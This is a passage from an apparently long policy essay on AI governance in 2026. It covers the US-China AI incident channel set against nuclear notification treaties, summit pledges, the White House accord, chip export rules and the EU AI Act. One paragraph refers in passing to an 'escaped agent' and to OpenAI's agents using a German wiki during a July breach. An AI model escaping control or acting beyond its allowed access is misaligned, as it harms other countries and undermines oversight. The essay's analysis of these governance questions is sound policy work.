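The two texts otherwise match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. It is less clear how much either side gave up to reach the agreement. The leaders also extended a trade truce by two months and promised a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). An AI channel may have been an easy addition to a summit that both leaders wanted to call a success.

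### The channel and the 1986 duty to notify

The table compares the channel with its closest nuclear precedent, the 1986 convention on early notification.

| | 1986 convention | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety | Not published |
| Content | What happened, when and where, followed by details such as the likely cause and the measures taken | Not published |
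| Deadline | Immediately, with further details promptly, but no fixed number of hours | Not published |
| Recipients | The IAEA and the states that may be affected | The other government |

The two governments have therefore published only one of the four terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither published text obliges anyone to use the channel, so an American or Chinese official could decide not to call without breaking a published promise. By contrast, a treaty requires states to report serious reactor accidents.

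Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. The July breach mostly hit American companies, so under that test Washington might well have decided that it had nothing to report to Beijing. The 1986 convention leaves similar discretion to the country that has the accident. A state is also unlikely to report an incident that began with its own hacking, just as the nuclear weapons states kept weapons accidents out of the convention's reporting duty.

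A channel between two governments leaves out almost every country that an escaped agent could reach. The Germans whose wiki OpenAI's agents used, for example, would have learned nothing from a call between Washington and Beijing. The IAEA passes on what it learns about a nuclear accident to its members, but no agency does this for AI.

Governments can define terms for reporting AI incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Each period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved.

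The United States and China may have agreed on terms and kept them confidential, or they may still be negotiating. Rivals can reach agreements without secrecy, though. In a published 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war.

The AI channel resembles that agreement more than the reactor convention, because one of its uses would be to keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned in May that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A phone call could remove that danger without changing how anyone builds AI. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism needs no strategic trust, only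 an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities. Both *c* and *a* in the adoption condition are close to zero for such a channel, so the two governments' acceptance of it is little evidence of whether they would accept a safety standard.

Sun also wanted the governments to name responsible departments and specify which incidents they must report, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Zhou Bo, from the same centre, asked for clear conditions for making contact. They made these suggestions before the summit, and neither published text adopted them.

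Direct lines between the United States and China have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the AI mechanism also lacks private-sector involvement. This is a serious gap because officials cannot report what a company hasn't noticed or disclosed.

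### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

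The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence about AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, but describes an action plan for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides. It does not mention guardrails, military decisions, the incident channel or the exchange due that month.

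So the military agreement rests on Bessent's word. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Its meaning depends on those details. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in the decisions but may not make them safer.

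At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with what he told NBC, because a government can reject global regulation and still make a deal with its main rival. But it means any guardrails would probably be bilateral.

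### The White House accord

The United States has done more at home than abroad. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

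The US government acted without waiting for China or any other country to promise the same. The adoption condition predicts this when a state expects enough harm at home (*ph*) to justify the cost. The government also lowered the cost by dealing with all six companies together, because none of them loses ground to the others by hiring auditors.

The commitments are modest, however. Audited companies can still train whatever they like, so the accord does little to reduce the American lead. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no common standard to audit against. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face embarrassment or a stricter law later. Foreign governments have no part in the audits, although their citizens would benefit if the audits prevented an accident.

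Companies have sometimes accepted foreign review more readily than their governments have. In 2024, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI let Britain's AI safety institute test new models before release, alongside its American counterpart. The British government had no legal power to require this, so the companies could agree to it without Washington conceding that any foreign body had authority over them.

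### Chip rules and export controls

The clearest sacrifices the American and Chinese governments have imposed on their companies serve the competition between the two countries. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import from the United States. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, and the chip dispute remained unresolved afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

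The chip rule restricts a rival, and American chipmakers and cloud companies lose sales because of it. It could also reduce a shared risk if a longer lead gave American developers time to be careful, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues implies. Dario Amodei holds a version of this view. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, he also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world. But the rule does not require American companies to use the extra time for safety.

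The rule also differs from conditional market access. A country that loses routes for falling below ICAO's standards can regain them by improving its oversight, but a Chinese developer can't get chips by making its models safer, because the restriction depends on the customer's nationality. The rule therefore adds nothing to *m* for Chinese companies or the Chinese government when they consider a safety standard. Washington could later offer to relax the rule in return for Chinese safety measures, but it has announced no such offer.

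China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need a licence to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models without a licence through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

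China's commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, but the draft treats online access and open models lightly, and these are the easiest ways for a foreign criminal to use a Chinese system. The draft seems better suited to keeping know-how in China. It could be more useful for safety if officials required tests of dangerous abilities for licences, including those for open models.

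Competition and safety are also hard to separate as motives in the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Distillation narrows the American lead, and it can also reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards, so stopping it might serve both aims.

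### A law with a market behind it

The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for frontier AI into law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. American companies that offer such models in Europe must comply, even though the United States has not agreed to the rules.

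The table sorts the main acts by level of buy-in and asks whether they restrict a rival or reduce a shared risk.

| Act | Level of buy-in | Restricts a rival? | Reduces a shared risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Joining, with no standard to adopt | No | Not directly |
| UN Global Dialogue | Joining, with no standard to adopt | No | Not directly |
| US-China incident channel | Joining, on terms mostly unpublished | No | If they use it |
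| White House accord | Practice and outside review, both voluntary and domestic | No | Probably, if companies keep to it |
| EU AI Act | Binding law in member states | Burdens foreign developers, but is open to them | Probably |
| US chip rule | None | Yes | Only if the US uses its lead to be careful |
| China's draft export controls | None | To some extent | Very little so far |

ICAO's members have reached the fourth level by accepting outside review of how they oversee their own aviation industries. No state has done this for frontier AI, and none could have, because no international body has a standard for frontier AI to review states against.

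### Exposure and cost again

The table applies Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme to frontier AI. The placings are estimates, since nobody has measured exposure or cost.

| | Exposure to harm | Cost of a strict standard | Expected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | Intermediate |
| China | High | High | Intermediate |
| European Union | High | Fairly low, with few frontier developers | Pusher |
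| Rich states without frontier developers | High | Low | Pusher |
| Poor states without frontier developers | Lower for cyberattacks, high for an engineered disease | Low | Pusher or bystander |

The EU's actions fit this explanation best, including its partial retreat. A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties would have fallen on many European businesses. The EU kept the duties for the most capable models, whose developers are mostly American.

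The prediction for the United States and China is too vague to test well. An intermediate state has reasons both to accept and to reject standards, and both governments have held talks about shared danger while taking measures against each other. The scheme also leaves out domestic politics. The American government signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and rejected the Paris statement in 2025. Its leadership changed much more in those fifteen months than its exposure and costs did.

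Many states without frontier developers, like some IAEA members without nuclear power, seem to care at least as much about getting the technology as about strict rules. Zhou describes China's international cooperation on AI as largely a response to the development needs of poorer countries, through open-source models, infrastructure and training. States with no developers to regulate would be expected to push hard for strict rules, as Austria did on reactors, but a strict standard that delayed open models could harm them too.

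### What the public fears

Public opinion might be a more direct measure of how much danger people perceive. For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea.

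In a larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), 70% of the more than 48,000 respondents in 47 countries thought AI needed regulation.

Pew's survey results are weak evidence about state policy. The American public is among the most worried about AI, yet its government has been the firmest opponent of global rules. South Korea's public is the least worried of those surveyed, but the country hosted the second AI safety summit in 2024 and brought a broad AI law into force in January 2026. Pew's question was about AI in daily life, so a person could answer "concerned" because of a threatened job or a child's homework without thinking about harm from abroad. Even voters who fear a catastrophe may choose a government for other reasons. The survey also did not include China.

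### Why many doubt that an "IAEA for AI" will follow

Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that competition between states, weak international institutions and disagreement over priorities make ambitious new bodies unrealistic. They would rather strengthen and connect existing institutions. The events of 2026 mostly support their argument. Governments created an advisory panel, a discussion forum and a communication channel, none of which has authority over developers.

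Some sceptics think that even the US-China talks should have modest aims. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for an exchange of technical best practice on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse, with technical experts in both delegations. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. This would avoid the subjects most likely to end the talks, but it would also remove most of what either government could offer the other in return for accepting a burdensome standard. The proposal therefore suits sharing knowledge better than building a regime.

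Others expect cooperation on shared dangers to continue without reducing the rivalry. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees America's zero-sum approach as the main problem, but that the two countries could still work together where their interests coincide. Harjani expected the competition to change little because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

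The sceptics could be wrong if a much worse accident changed what governments were willing to accept. Chernobyl led governments to accept the emergency conventions, but not binding safety standards or inspections. An AI accident on that scale might therefore lead them to publish terms for the incident channel long before they set up an inspectorate.
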